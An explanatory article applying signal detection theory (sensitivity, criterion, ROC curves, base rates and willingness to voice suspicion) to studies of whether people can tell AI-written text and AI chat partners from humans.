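# Can people spot AI? Separating the ability to detect it from the willingness to say so

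## Hits, false alarms and the threshold for calling something AI

Human detection of AI is people's ability to tell AI-written text or an AI conversation partner from a human one without the help of software. Interest in it goes back to Alan Turing's 1950 imitation game, in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with hidden partners and tries to pick out the machine. Tests now include letting strangers chat, asking people to sort essays, and posting AI comments on a forum and watching for complaints. Many of these studies end in an undetectability claim, a published conclusion that people cannot tell AI output or an AI agent from a human.

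Claims that people can't spot AI often rest on the observation that nobody said "that is AI", or that people who had to answer were right about half the time. Both results depend on how well people can detect AI and on how much evidence they want before they say so. Signal detection theory, which psychologists adapted from statistical decision theory in the 1950s, gives a separate number for each.

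In a covert experiment on Reddit, researchers at the University of Zurich ran AI accounts among users who could give awards to comments that changed their minds. Their draft paper, quoted in Live Science's *AI researchers ran a secret experiment on Reddit users*, noted that users "never raised concerns" about AI authorship. But this doesn't distinguish users who felt fairly sure a comment was AI and said nothing from users who never wondered.

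An average score near 50% can hide the fact that people noticed a difference between human and AI work. *Assessing LLMs in Art Contexts* (2025) describes a test at a public science forum in October 2024, where visitors tried to tell human art critiques from AI ones. They were right 51.4% of the time across five questions, which the paper treats as close to guessing. But on one question, a piece of satire, only about a third of visitors chose correctly, which is reliably worse than guessing. Those visitors noticed some difference between the critiques and drew the wrong conclusion from it. Scores on the other four questions averaged 56.3%, though none of the four differed reliably from 50% on its own.

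### From a cue in the text to an entry in the record

Several things must happen before a researcher can record an accusation of AI use. The text must contain cues, such as dense punctuation or a lack of typos, and the reader must notice them. The reader must then form a suspicion, meaning a private belief that something is probably AI, and decide to voice it, in a place where the researcher is looking. If any of these steps fails, the researcher records no accusation and can't tell from its absence which step failed.

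Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond pass or fail*, use the word "encoding" for the information a text holds about its source, and "readout" for what a judge extracts from it. A better judge could overcome a failure of readout, but no judge can beat chance if encoding fails. To separate these cases, they collected answers to short stories about deception, irony and misunderstanding, some from people and some from OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-5. A simple statistical classifier, using features such as length, typos and punctuation, separated the human answers from GPT-4's with 98.3% accuracy and from GPT-5's with 92.5%. So GPT-5 wrote more like a person, but its answers still held most of the evidence of their source, and human judges extracted much less of it than the classifier did.

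The same gap shows up in live conversation. In *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction*, Yan, Jin and colleagues (2026) put undisclosed AI agents into small groups that worked on a task by text chat, then asked 786 participants which teammates were AI. Classifiers identified the AI agents from their chat behaviour with high accuracy, but participants relied on response speed, fluency and a scripted feel, which had little to do with who was AI.

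Just as much can be lost at a later stage, when people suspect AI but don't say so. The voicing rate is the share of people who suspect AI and express that suspicion where the researcher can see it, out of all those who suspect it. In a hypothetical forum where 40% of readers suspect a comment and the voicing rate is 5%, 2% of readers make an accusation. If 50 such readers act independently, there is a 36% chance that none of them says anything, although about 20 of them suspect the comment.

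### Two curves and a threshold

Suppose a judge reads a large batch of texts, half human and half AI. Signal detection theory treats the judge's overall impression of how AI-like each text is as a single number. AI texts get higher numbers on average, but the numbers vary within each group because some people write stiffly, some AI text is loose and odd, and the judge's attention wanders. On a graph, the numbers form two overlapping bell curves, with the human texts on the left and the AI texts on the right. A text in the overlap could have come from either source.

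The judge still has to answer. In the model, the judge fixes a threshold somewhere along the line and answers "AI" whenever the impression exceeds it. That gives four possible outcomes:

| | Judge answers "AI" | Judge answers "human" |
|---|---|---|
| **AI text** | hit | miss |
| **Human text** | false alarm | correct rejection |

The hit rate is the share of AI texts that the judge calls AI, and the false alarm rate is the share of human texts that the judge calls AI. Misses and correct rejections make up the rest, so the two rates fully describe a judge's yes-or-no answers. Both rates fall as the threshold moves to the right and rise as it moves to the left. A judge can get more hits and fewer false alarms at once only if the curves overlap less.

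*Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) describes an old finding that people seem to need a stronger stimulus to recognise swear words than neutral words. One explanation was that the mind shields itself from unpleasant material. Another is that people see the swear word perfectly well but want to be quite sure before they say it aloud to an experimenter, because a false alarm would be embarrassing. People who call a stranger's writing AI-generated risk similar embarrassment if the stranger turns out to have written it.

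Two formulas turn the rates into measures of ability and caution:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

The function z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, which is centered at 0 and has a standard deviation of 1. It returns the point with that share of the area under the curve to its left. Half the area lies to the left of 0, so z(0.50) = 0. Similarly, z(0.69) is about 0.5 and z(0.84) is about 1. Shares below one half give negative values, such as about −1 for z(0.16) and about −2 for z(0.02). Any spreadsheet can do the conversion. The reverse function, which converts a position back to a share, is written Φ.

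The first formula uses the false alarm rate to find how far the threshold lies from the middle of the human curve, and the hit rate to find how far it lies from the middle of the AI curve. Subtracting one distance from the other cancels out the threshold and leaves the distance between the curves in standard deviations. This is the sensitivity, d′ (pronounced "d prime"). A value of 0 means the judge cannot tell the two apart, and a negative value means the judge finds human texts more AI-like than AI texts.

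The criterion, c, is the distance of the threshold from the midpoint between the curves. Positive values mean reluctance to answer "AI". Conventions vary, so anyone who recomputes published figures has to check which one was used. Stanislaw and Todorov point out that some authors drop the minus sign, which reverses the meaning. Others measure the threshold from the middle of the noise curve (here, the human one). A teaching exercise from WISE, a statistics education site, measures it this way for two judges with the same d′ of 1.81. Anita has 90% hits and 30% false alarms, and Bob has 68% and 9%. Their thresholds come out as 0.52 and 1.34, so both look cautious. On the c scale they are −0.38 and 0.44, which shows that Anita leans towards "yes" and Bob towards "no".

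Real data take a minute to run through the formulas. In *Can human intelligence safeguard against artificial intelligence?*, a 2024 experiment, people were 57% accurate on texts. They got 61% of the human texts right and 53% of the AI texts, so the hit rate was 53% and the false alarm rate 39%. That makes d′ about 0.35 and c about 0.10, a modest ability with a slight lean towards "human". (The study's own figure, an average over individual participants, is a d′ of 0.40.)

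Yan and colleagues found a hit rate of 31.7% and a false alarm rate of 27.6%. Their d′ is 0.117, with a 95% interval from −0.007 to 0.257, so participants had little ability to detect AI, if any. Yan and colleagues also report only a slight tendency to answer "human", but they measured it with β, the height of the AI curve at the threshold divided by the height of the human curve there. When d′ is near zero, the curves almost coincide, so β stays near 1 wherever the threshold lies. The criterion doesn't have this problem, and its value of 0.54 indicates a fair amount of reluctance to answer "AI".

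### One judge at several thresholds

A judge with d′ = 1 has a real but modest ability to detect AI text, better than in either of those two experiments. With the threshold exactly midway (c = 0), the judge has 69% hits and 31% false alarms. Moving only the threshold changes both rates while the ability stays the same. Accuracy here assumes a base rate of 50%, so half the texts are AI.

| Criterion (c) | Hit rate | False alarm rate | Accuracy |
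|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 93% | 69% | 62% |
| 0 | 69% | 31% | 69% |
| 0.75 | 40% | 11% | 65% |
| 1.5 | 16% | 2% | 57% |
| 2.5 | 2% | 0.1% | 51% |

At c = 1.5 the judge doesn't label 84% of the AI texts as AI, but this is because of the threshold. The judge's impressions of the texts are the same as in the row where the judge caught 69% of them. Calling the missed texts "unnoticed" would be misleading, since the judge may have found some of them suspicious, but not suspicious enough to call AI. At c = 2.5 accuracy is 51%, about the same as guessing, even though the judge's ability to detect AI hasn't changed. This kind of caution isn't necessarily a mistake, since the best threshold depends on how common AI texts are and how serious each kind of error is.

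The cautious judge's ability still shows in the ratio of the hit rate to the false alarm rate. At c = 1.5, the judge calls AI texts "AI" seven times as often as human texts, whereas a judge with no ability would do so equally often for both. A hit rate alone therefore can't show whether a judge can detect AI. A 16% hit rate gives d′ = 1 if the false alarm rate is 2%, d′ = 0 if it is 16%, and a negative d′ if it is 30%. A field study that counts accusations against its own AI accounts but not against comparable humans lacks the false alarm rate needed to calculate d′.

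If a judge never answers "AI", the hit and false-alarm rates are both zero, and z has no finite value for either, so d′ can't be calculated. Stanislaw and Todorov mention that most researchers then assume d′ = 0. This convention may be harmless in a hearing test, but in a study of accusations it means recording judges as unable to detect AI when they may only have been unwilling to say so.

### Forced choice

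One way to remove the threshold is to use a forced choice, in which the judge sees one human item and one AI item and must say which is which. The judge cannot decline to answer or call both items human, and only has to pick the one that seems more like AI.

If the model holds, accuracy in a forced choice is Φ(d′/√2). The difference between the two impressions averages d′, and its standard deviation is √2 because both impressions vary randomly, each with a standard deviation of 1. The judge is right whenever the difference falls on the correct side of zero. For d′ = 1, that happens 76% of the time, so the judge who catches 16% of AI texts at c = 1.5 would pick the AI text in about three of every four pairs. The formula can also be used to find d′ from accuracy. An accuracy of 60% corresponds to a d′ of 0.36, and 90% to a d′ of 1.81.

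Forced choice removes the reluctance to say "AI", but not every bias. Landy notes in *Signal Detection Theory* that people often favor the first or the second position. Zhao and colleagues, whose judges all made forced choices, found no such bias in people judging GPT-4's answers. When GPT-4 was the judge, it strongly favored whichever answer came first.

The wording of the question also affected how well people did, which the simple model does not predict. Half the trials asked for the AI answer and half for the human one. Each trial showed one answer of each kind, so the two questions were equivalent. Yet people reached a d′ of 0.77 against GPT-5 when they looked for the AI and 0.27 when they looked for the human. The wording seems to change which cues people weigh. When GPT-4 was the judge and was asked for the human answer, it scored −1.11, because it treated length as a sign of a human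 author when the longer answers were mostly the AI's. A score that far below zero means that GPT-4 separated the two sources well but swapped the labels.

When a task presents items in pairs, some authors report d′ for the pair and others for the single item. In Landy's geometry, the pair value is √2 times as large, so a reader has to know which one a paper gives before comparing it with the d′ from a yes-or-no task.

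### Confidence ratings and the ROC curve

Researchers can also use ratings, which suit material that does not come in pairs. Instead of answering yes or no, the judge rates each item on a scale, say from 1 ("sure it is human") to 5 ("sure it is AI"). The researcher can then set the threshold in four different places. If only the 5s count as "AI", the judge is very cautious. If the 4s and 5s count, the judge is less cautious, and so on until every rating except 1 counts. Each threshold gives a hit rate and a false alarm rate from the same set of answers.

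Plotting the hit rate against the false alarm rate for all these cuts traces the ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve. For a judge with no ability, the curve is the diagonal, where both rates are equal. For better judges, it bends towards the top left corner. The area under the curve, or AUC, runs from 0.5 for no ability to 1 for a perfect judge, and it measures sensitivity without fixing a criterion.

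The area under the curve (AUC) is the probability that a randomly chosen AI text gives a stronger impression of being AI than a randomly chosen human text. Landy proves that this equals forced-choice accuracy. For d′ = 1, both are 0.76. It follows that d′ = √2 × z(AUC). *Represented but misread* (2026) uses this conversion to score language models as judges of AI text.

*Does AI-Generated Scientific Text Follow Human Argumentation Patterns?* (2026) used a five-point scale like this one. A single informed reader judged 120 introductions to research articles, half of them written by the AI model Claude, without knowing the proportion. The reader got 108 right, mistaking six AI introductions for human ones and six human introductions for AI. The hit rate was 90% and the false alarm rate 10%, which gives a d′ of 2.56 and a c of 0. One expert's results don't show how well people in general can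 detect AI text, but they are enough to refute the claim that nobody can.

Even a three-way answer yields a small ROC curve. Yan and colleagues let participants reply "not sure", which they did in 16% of judgments. Their hit and false alarm rates count those replies as a failure to say "AI". Counting them as "AI" instead raises the hit rate from 32% to 48% and the false alarm rate from 28% to 44%. The criterion drops from 0.54 to 0.10, while d′ changes little, from 0.12 to 0.09. Sensitivity is low at both thresholds, so the placement of the threshold doesn't explain it in this study.

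The same participants rated how human each teammate seemed on a seven-point scale. AI teammates averaged 5.10 and human teammates 5.40, a difference too large to attribute to chance. The difference is about 0.18 standard deviations, which is inside the interval around the categorical d′, so the two results are consistent. The finer rating scale could detect an effect that the three-way answer was too coarse to establish.

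### When the assumptions fail

The formulas for d′ and c assume that both curves are normal (bell-shaped), that they have the same spread, and that the judge's threshold stays constant. A single pair of rates cannot test any of these assumptions, but ratings can test whether the spreads are equal. Using percent correct instead does not avoid making assumptions. *ROC curve analyses of eyewitness identification decisions* explains that every accuracy measure calculated from one pair of rates implies a particular ROC shape, whether or not the researcher has thought about it.

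The best-documented problem with d′ is unequal spread. Suppose AI texts vary more than human ones, with a standard deviation of 1.25 against 1, and lie one unit higher on average. A judge whose threshold is half a unit above the human average gets a d′ of 0.90. Raising the threshold to two units increases d′ to 1.20, even though the judge has only become more cautious. If human texts vary more, raising the threshold lowers d′ and makes the judge seem less able to detect AI.

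In recognition memory tests, memory strength typically has a spread about 25% wider for items people have seen before than for new ones. That figure can't be assumed to hold for AI detection, but the humanness ratings collected by Yan and colleagues hint at a similar difference. The intervals around their average ratings imply a spread of roughly 1.8 points for AI teammates and 1.5 for human ones.

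Levi, Danino and colleagues (2026), in *Reject common measures like d′ and Corrected Recognition, embrace da*, simulated pairs of conditions with identical sensitivity but different thresholds. They ran 10,000 experiments for each of 1,962 settings and counted how often each measure showed a difference in sensitivity that was not there. With unequal spreads, d′ and percent correct showed these false differences far more often than the nominal 5%. Larger samples increased the error rate because they estimate the biased value more precisely, so such a false result will replicate. The AUC also failed in many settings when they calculated it by joining the points with straight lines, because the area this method cuts off depends on where the points lie.

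Their remedy is a relative of d′ that takes the unequal spread into account:

d<sub>a</sub> = √(2/(1 + s²)) × [z(hit rate) − s × z(false alarm rate)]

Here s is the spread of the human curve divided by the spread of the AI curve. The researcher estimates it from the slope of the ROC curve after converting both axes with z. In the example where the AI curve has a spread of 1.25 and the human curve a spread of 1, s is 0.8 and d<sub>a</sub> is 0.88 at both thresholds. The drawback is that each judge has to give enough ratings to produce at least three usable points on the ROC curve.

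d′ assumes bell curves, and AI text may break that assumption. Suppose 15% of AI texts contain a dead giveaway, such as a leftover line of chatbot boilerplate, and the other 85% are indistinguishable from human writing. A strict judge with 1% false alarms will have 16% hits and a d′ of 1.33. A lax judge with 50% false alarms will have 57.5% hits and a d′ of only 0.19. Neither value shows that both judges can identify a few AI texts with certainty and can only guess about the rest.

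Thresholds also drift. Landy cites experiments in which the criterion moved within a single block of trials, and a reader who has just caught one bot will probably look harder at the next few messages. A drifting threshold lowers the calculated d′ just as a noisier impression would. If the threshold varies at random with a standard deviation of 1, a true d′ of 1 is measured as 0.71. Pooling people whose thresholds differ has a similar effect.

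Researchers can test the model directly by changing something that should move only the threshold. *Represented but misread* did this with its language-model judges by reversing the order of the two answer options and telling the judges that 20, 50 or 80% of the texts were AI. If d′ shifts along with c, the two measures have not separated the ability to detect AI from the threshold for those judges.

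## How base rates, costs and norms make a capable judge stay silent

A judge who knows that one text in twenty comes from an AI should require stronger evidence before answering "AI" than a judge who knows that half do. A judge who would face serious consequences for a false accusation should also require stronger evidence. Decision theory combines these two considerations into one best threshold for answering "AI". For a judge of modest ability, that threshold is often so high that the judge should almost never give that answer.

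### The best threshold

The judge stands to gain or lose something from each of the four possible outcomes. A hit may expose a cheat, a miss leaves the judge fooled, a correct pass leaves an honest writer in peace, and a false accusation insults one. Landy derives the best threshold by comparing what the judge can expect to gain from each answer.

Suppose that after reading a text, the judge puts the probability that it is AI at q. If the text is AI, answering "AI" rather than "human" earns the value of a hit and avoids the cost of a miss. If the text is human, the same answer gives up the value of a correct pass and incurs the cost of a false accusation. Answering "AI" therefore pays when

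q/(1 − q) > (value of a correct pass + cost of a false accusation) / (value of a hit + cost of a miss)

The left side is the odds that the text is AI. By Bayes' rule, these equal the odds before reading, p/(1 − p), where p is the base rate, multiplied by the likelihood ratio. The likelihood ratio is the height of the AI curve at the judge's impression divided by the height of the human curve there. So the judge should answer "AI" when

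likelihood ratio > [(1 − p)/p] × [(value of a correct pass + cost of a false accusation) / (value of a hit + cost of a miss)]

The right side is the best value of β, the ratio of the two heights at the threshold. If the curves are normal and equally wide, the logarithm of the likelihood ratio is d′ times the distance from the midpoint. The best criterion is then

c = ln(β)/d′

*Affective Bias Through the Lens of Signal Detection Theory* gives the formula in this form. Landy measures from the middle of the human curve instead, which adds d′/2.

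For a judge with d′ = 1, a base rate of 5%, and values and costs that make the second bracket equal 1, β is 0.95/0.05 = 19 and c is ln(19), or 2.94. The middle of the AI curve is half a unit above the midpoint, so the threshold is 2.44 standard deviations above the middle of that curve. Only 0.7% of AI texts give an impression that strong. The table adds a judge with d′ = 2 and cases where the second bracket equals 5, described here for short as false accusations being five times as costly.

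| Base rate | Cost of false accusations | β | Best c (d′ = 1) | Hit rate (d′ = 1) | Hit rate (d′ = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | equal | 1 | 0 | 69% | 84% |
| 50% | five times | 5 | 1.61 | 13% | 58% |
| 5% | equal | 19 | 2.94 | 0.7% | 32% |
| 5% | five times | 95 | 4.55 | 0.003% | 10% |

The effects of base rates and costs on the criterion add together (1.61 + 2.94 = 4.55). Hit rates fall much faster than you would expect from this sum, because the threshold moves into the thin tail of the AI curve.

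At a base rate of 5%, someone who answers "human" every time is 95% accurate. The judge with d′ = 1 and the best possible threshold is 95.01% accurate, so the ability is real but has almost no practical use in that setting. With the threshold at the midpoint, the same judge would catch 69% of the AI texts, but false alarms would reduce accuracy to 69%.

Dividing by d′ also means that less able judges should be more cautious. The 2024 experiment in which people were 57% accurate on texts gave a d′ of about 0.35. If the base rate is 5% and false accusations and misses are equally bad, the best criterion for a judge with that d′ is 8.4, which is so high that the judge would never accuse anyone.

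The consequences of errors can also make a judge more willing to speak up. Landy gives the example of an airport baggage screener, for whom a false alarm means an annoyed passenger and a miss could mean a bomb on a plane. With a base rate of 5%, the best threshold would return to the midpoint if misses mattered 19 times as much as false alarms. A teacher or a fraud investigator may be in a somewhat similar position. A stranger reading a forum usually isn't, because accusing an account of being AI risks personal embarrassment for a benefit that everyone shares.

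### How often an accusation is right

Suppose a judge has a hit rate of 70% and a false alarm rate of 10%, which is a d′ of 1.81. Among 1,000 texts with a base rate of 5%, the judge flags 35 of the 50 AI texts and 95 of the 950 human ones, so only 27% of the 130 accusations are correct. If misses and false alarms were equally bad, the same judge using the best threshold would catch 23% of the AI texts, and a little over two thirds of the accusations would be correct.

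Detection software has the same problem. *Who Wrote This?* (2026) gives the example of a pile of 10,000 essays, 100 of them written by AI, and a detector that catches 95 of those 100. If its false alarm rate were 5%, it would also flag 495 of the 9,900 human essays, and only 16% of its flags would be right. The paper warns that a detector calibrated on equal numbers of human and AI texts may give misleading probabilities in a classroom where AI essays are much rarer. People who learned to spot AI in a quiz where half the texts were AI would have the same problem on a forum.

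### How real judges set their thresholds

People adjust their thresholds to odds and payoffs, but usually by less than they should. In *Type-1 and type-2 decisions feature computational noise of similar magnitude*, Zheng, Xue and colleagues (2026) showed 319 people two squares for 0.3 seconds, one with 100 dots and the other with 85, and asked which had more. On some trials, a cue said that one side was three times as likely to be correct. On others, a correct answer on one side earned three points instead of one. The best β is 3 in both cases. When a cue favoring the left came before the dots, the median criterion for answering "right" was 0.58 with unequal odds (ideal 0.76) and 0.19 with unequal points (ideal 0.69).

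The result for odds is less certain than it looks, because the cues were valid on only 66% of trials. The true odds were therefore about 2 to 1, for which the ideal criterion would be about 0.48. But participants got no feedback after each trial, and their thresholds were the same in both halves of the experiment, so they probably believed the cues. This problem doesn't affect the result for points. Zheng and colleagues mention the usual explanation, that people would rather be right than earn more.

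If that carries over to AI detection, the consequences of a false accusation would silence fewer people than the formula implies. But participants who were wrong only missed a chance to earn a few points, which is a poor proxy for insulting someone in public.

People's thresholds also fall further short of the ideal when the evidence is weak. *Suboptimal but intact integration of Bayesian components during perceptual decision-making in autism* varied both image contrast and base rates, and found that thresholds were further from the ideal at low contrast. This is partly because the ideal becomes extreme when d′ is small. A reader with a d′ of 0.35 is unlikely to adopt the ideal criterion of 8.4, and will probably make more accusations than that criterion would produce.

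*Dubious decision evidence and criterion flexibility in recognition memory* reviews several explanations for these shortfalls. People may estimate the strongest and weakest impressions they are likely to have and set their threshold somewhere between them. Or they may misjudge the base rate, the payoffs or how similar the two kinds of item are. Someone reading comments from strangers has little information about any of these.

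### When the target is rare

Psychologists have studied rare targets for years because in baggage and cancer screening, well under 1% of cases contain anything to find. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications on visual search. Each compared a condition in which 1 to 30% of displays held a target with one in which 40 to 60% did. The criterion was 1.80 standard deviations higher when targets were rare (95% interval 1.46 to 2.14), which is a large effect. Rarity can raise the share of missed targets from 10% to between 30 and 40%.

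The true shift may be smaller, though there is little doubt about its direction. Small studies reported larger shifts than big ones, which can happen when journals favor striking results, and fewer than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons had usable data.

Josephs, Fosco and Oliva (2024), in *Effects of Browsing Conditions and Visual Alert Design on Human Susceptibility to Deepfakes*, found the same pattern with AI-made videos. People watched silent clips of faces, called each one real or fake, and learned after every answer whether they were right. When half the clips were fake, they caught 73.3% of the fakes. When only 20% were fake, another group caught 54.8%. The criterion rose sharply and sensitivity did not change significantly. If d′ was still 1.29, as in the first group, a hit rate of 54.8% puts the criterion at about 0.5. The formula gives 1.07 for equal costs, so these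 viewers moved their thresholds roughly half as far as they should have.

Feedback probably matters a good deal, because people learn from it that targets are rare. Caruso and colleagues found that feedback after every trial increased the criterion shift by about one standard deviation. They also describe experiments without feedback in which people became *more* willing to put ambiguous items in a category as it became rarer.

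*Human Detection of Political Speech Deepfakes across Transcripts, Audio, and Video* (Groh, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues, 2022) found that people were less ready to answer "fabricated" when most of the speeches they saw were fabricated. The 1,006 participants each saw 20 speeches by Joe Biden and Donald Trump, of which either 4 or 16 were fabricated. They weren't told the proportion or given any feedback. The hit rate was 5.8 percentage points lower in the group that saw 16 fabrications than in the group that saw 4, and the false alarm rate was 7.2 points lower. An ideal judge who knew the proportions would have answered "fabricated" more readily when there were more fabrications. Groh and colleagues suggest that people don't expect so many fakes. Participants may also have judged each speech against the others they had just seen.

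A reader's threshold for calling a comment AI-written depends on how common the reader thinks such comments are. Someone who believes that AI writes one comment in a hundred may stay silent in a thread where it writes half. Forums seldom confirm or refute a suspicion, so the belief goes uncorrected.

### Whether rarity also lowers sensitivity

In the meta-analysis, sensitivity was 0.13 standard deviations lower when targets were rare, with an interval from −0.11 to 0.37. Rarity may therefore reduce sensitivity slightly, but this effect is much smaller than its effect on the criterion.

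Zheng and colleagues found that participants' measured d′ was lower with biased cues than with neutral ones, by between 0.1 and 0.3 on average depending on the type of cue. The task and the dots were the same, so it is unlikely that people had become worse at seeing them. Zheng and colleagues attribute the loss to noise in the threshold. In their model, a threshold far from the neutral point varies more from trial to trial, which lowers the measured d′. In most of their conditions, people who shifted their thresholds further also lost more d′. In AI detection, measured d′ is therefore likely to underestimate the ability of very cautious judges.

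Rarity could also reduce sensitivity indirectly, because people who don't expect AI may read less carefully. Josephs and colleagues didn't test this, but they found that sensitivity fell when people saw only two seconds of each clip or had to count digits while watching. A forum user who skims comments on a phone is probably closer to those conditions than to a laboratory task in which people must judge every item.

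### From suspicion to accusation

The formula treats suspecting a text and calling it AI as a single act, but base rates and the harm of a false accusation affect the two differently. A reader suspects a text only when q exceeds 50%, and the base rate affects q directly. The harm of a false accusation changes only how high q should be before the reader speaks. If a false accusation is five times as bad as missing an AI text, q has to exceed 5/6, or about 83%.

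With a base rate of 50%, a judge with d′ = 1 suspects 69% of AI texts but should accuse only 13%. Someone who sees only the accusations would miss four fifths of the suspicions. Consciousness researchers face a similar problem. *Criterion placement threatens the construct validity of neural measures of consciousness* points out that an observer may report one stimulus as seen and another as unseen, depending on the threshold, even when both produce the same experience. In a survey it cites, about two thirds of a large group of consciousness researchers doubted that payoffs change what people consciously perceive.

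A two-stage model keeps suspicion and speech apart. Here the hit rate and false alarm rate are the shares of AI and human items that arouse suspicion, whether or not anyone hears about it:

visible accusations against AI = hit rate × voicing rate

visible accusations against humans = false alarm rate × voicing rate

If the voicing rate is the same in both lines, it cancels when one divides them, which leaves the ratio of the hit rate to the false alarm rate. This isn't enough to find d′. Suppose that readers accuse 4% of AI comments and 1% of human ones. All of these combinations fit:

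| Voicing rate | Hit rate | False alarm rate | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 4% | 1% | 0.58 |
| 20% | 20% | 5% | 0.80 |
| 10% | 40% | 10% | 1.03 |
| 5% | 80% | 20% | 1.68 |

When AI comments draw more accusations than human comments, calculating d′ directly from the accusations gives a lower bound, here 0.58. This is because d′ is lowest if readers voice every suspicion, and it rises as the voicing rate falls. There is no upper bound, because at a voicing rate of 4% readers would suspect every AI comment and d′ would be infinite.

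False accusations of AI use can be counted only if the accused writers are known to be human. Researchers who measure AI text on the web ensure this by using old pages. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) uses control pages from before 2022 and counts every flag on them as a false alarm. Forum comments from those years could serve the same purpose if today's readers saw them without dates.

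The assumption of equal voicing rates is more fragile. People are probably more willing to speak when they feel surer, and the AI texts they suspect will on average look more suspicious than the human ones. In the example where false accusations carry a high penalty, the judge accuses 19% of the suspected AI texts but only 6% of the suspected human ones, so the ratio of accusations is 7.6 while the ratio of suspicions is 2.2. The bias could also run the other way. If readers find AI comments polite and helpful, and are half as likely to challenge a suspected AI comment as a suspected human one, a suspicion ratio of 2 would become an accusation ratio of 1, and the readers would seem unable to detect AI.

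When nobody accuses an AI, we learn even less about whether people can detect it. If 1,000 independent chances to accuse an AI produce no accusation, we can be 95% confident that the hit rate (how often people detect the AI) multiplied by the voicing rate (how often they say so when they do) is below 0.3%. The hit rate could still be almost 30% if the voicing rate is 1%, and it could be anything if the voicing rate is 0.3% or less. The absence of complaints in the Zurich experiment on Reddit therefore limits only the product of the two rates.

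A thousand people reading the same comment don't provide a thousand independent chances to detect AI, either. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* found that AI texts that were easy for one software detector to recognise tended to be easy for another. If human readers are similar, an unusually convincing comment could fool nearly all of them, and their silence would be evidence about that comment only.

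### Norms against accusing and norms against guessing

Some communities discourage people from calling a comment AI-generated unless they have good evidence. Others treat the accusation as rude or off topic, even when it is correct.

When people are expected to have good evidence before accusing someone of using AI, a false accusation has worse consequences, so they need to be more certain before they speak up. They still do so when a comment is blatantly AI-written.

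A norm against accusing penalizes the accuser by an amount, r, whether the accusation is right or wrong. If L is the value of a correct pass plus the loss from a false accusation, and G is the value of a hit plus the loss from a miss, the penalty changes the second bracket in the formula from L/G to (L + r)/(G − r). With L and G both equal to 1, a penalty of 0.5 triples β, and a penalty of 0.9 multiplies it by 19, as much as a base rate of 5% does. Once the penalty reaches 1, even someone who is certain has nothing to gain by speaking. People differ in how much they care about exposing AI, so the same penalty may silence some completely and only make others more careful.

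The two norms can lead to the same number of accusations against AI but affect humans differently. The table starts with a judge who has d′ = 1, a criterion of 0, and no reason to hold back.

| | AI texts accused | Human texts accused | Ratio | d′ from accusations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No norm | 69% | 31% | 2.2 | 1.0 |
| Norm raises the threshold to c = 1.5 | 16% | 2% | 7 | 1.0 |
| Norm silences 77% of suspicions at random | 16% | 7% | 2.2 | 0.47 |

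Both a higher threshold and random silencing make accusations rarer, but only the higher threshold makes them more accurate. To tell the two apart, a researcher needs accusations from before and after the norm, or from groups assigned to different norms. A single pair of rates isn't enough, because a judge with d′ = 0.47 and no inhibitions could also produce the last row. Merely counting accusations when people can post anonymously wouldn't separate them either, because anonymity should increase accusations under both norms.

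The most direct data would be people's private ratings of how likely each comment is to be AI and a record of which comments they publicly call AI. If the norm makes people wait for stronger evidence, accusations should be almost absent at low and middling ratings and common at the highest. If it keeps people quiet regardless of evidence, accusations should be rare even for comments they rate as certainly AI. Researchers can sharpen the test by including an unmistakable case, such as a comment that still contains a chatbot's offer to revise it.

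Another experiment by Groh and colleagues comes close to this test, though it had no norm against speaking. They showed 200 people real and fabricated speeches and asked only what came to mind. With video and sound, viewers voiced suspicion of 32.4% of the fabrications and 6% of the real speeches. In a separate experiment that asked people directly, they identified 72% of the same kind of fabrication and wrongly doubted 14% of the real speeches. Fabrications were suspected 5.4 times as often as real speeches without the question and 5.1 times as often with it. The lower rates without the question would therefore fit people voicing about 44% of their suspicions, whether right or wrong. A higher threshold for suspicion would not explain them on its own, because a false alarm rate of 6% should then have come with a hit rate of about 54%, not 32.4%.

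But the same 200 people also saw a video in which a man's face and glasses visibly transform, and 86.5% of the responses to it mentioned something fake. That could not happen if people voiced only 44% of their suspicions regardless of the evidence. More likely, viewers who weren't looking for fakes noticed fewer cues, or needed a more obvious one before they suspected a fake.

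## Experiments on suspicion that never arises or is never voiced

A reader who says nothing about AI may never have thought of it, or may have thought of it and kept quiet. Researchers have studied both possibilities. Some look for signs of suspicion in people who haven't been asked about AI. Others, in older research unrelated to AI, told participants an experiment's secret and counted how many admitted knowing it.

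### Emails from Alex

*People remain "blissfully ignorant" of AI use in everyday messages* (Dolan, 2026) describes two online experiments by Jiaqi Zhu and the psychologist Andras Molnar. In the first, 647 US adults imagined getting an email from someone called Alex. The email was a thank-you letter from a close friend, an application for a nanny job, a data analyst's cover letter, or a colleague's feedback on a marketing project. Neither the recruitment text nor the instructions mentioned AI. After reading the email, one group rated Alex immediately. The others first read a short description of chatbots and then learned that Alex had written every word, that a chatbot had written all of it, or that it could be either.

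Zhu and Molnar inferred suspicion from what people thought of Alex, the sender, without asking anyone whether they suspected AI. People rated Alex on ten traits, such as sincerity and diligence, and the researchers standardized these ratings and averaged them into one score. People think much less of a sender they know used AI, so a reader who suspects Alex of using it should rate Alex lower.

| What readers knew about the author | Average impression of Alex |
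|---|---|
| Alex wrote it | 0.39 |
| Nothing | 0.43 |
| Could be Alex or a chatbot | 0.13 |
| A chatbot wrote it | −0.94 |

Readers who knew nothing about the author thought as well of Alex as readers who believed Alex had written every word. Seven months later, Zhu and Molnar repeated the experiment with 654 new participants and other kinds of message, including texts apologizing for a canceled dinner and an online dating profile. This time participants also estimated how much mental effort the sender had put in. Those who knew nothing about the author assumed as much effort as those in the human-author group. Effort estimates are a better test of suspicion than ratings of Alex's character, because a reader might forgive a sender for using AI but would be unlikely to assume the sender had put in as much effort.

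People who often sent AI-written messages themselves were no more suspicious than anyone else. Molnar concludes in The Conversation that it doesn't occur to most people that AI might have written a message addressed to them.

### What an unchanged impression can hide

AI wrote all the messages in these experiments, including those falsely labeled as human, so the experiments compare what readers believed about the author, not how they reacted to human and AI writing. Without human texts, there is no false alarm rate, so d′ can't be calculated. The results can show whether readers become suspicious, but not that they are unable to tell AI writing from human writing.

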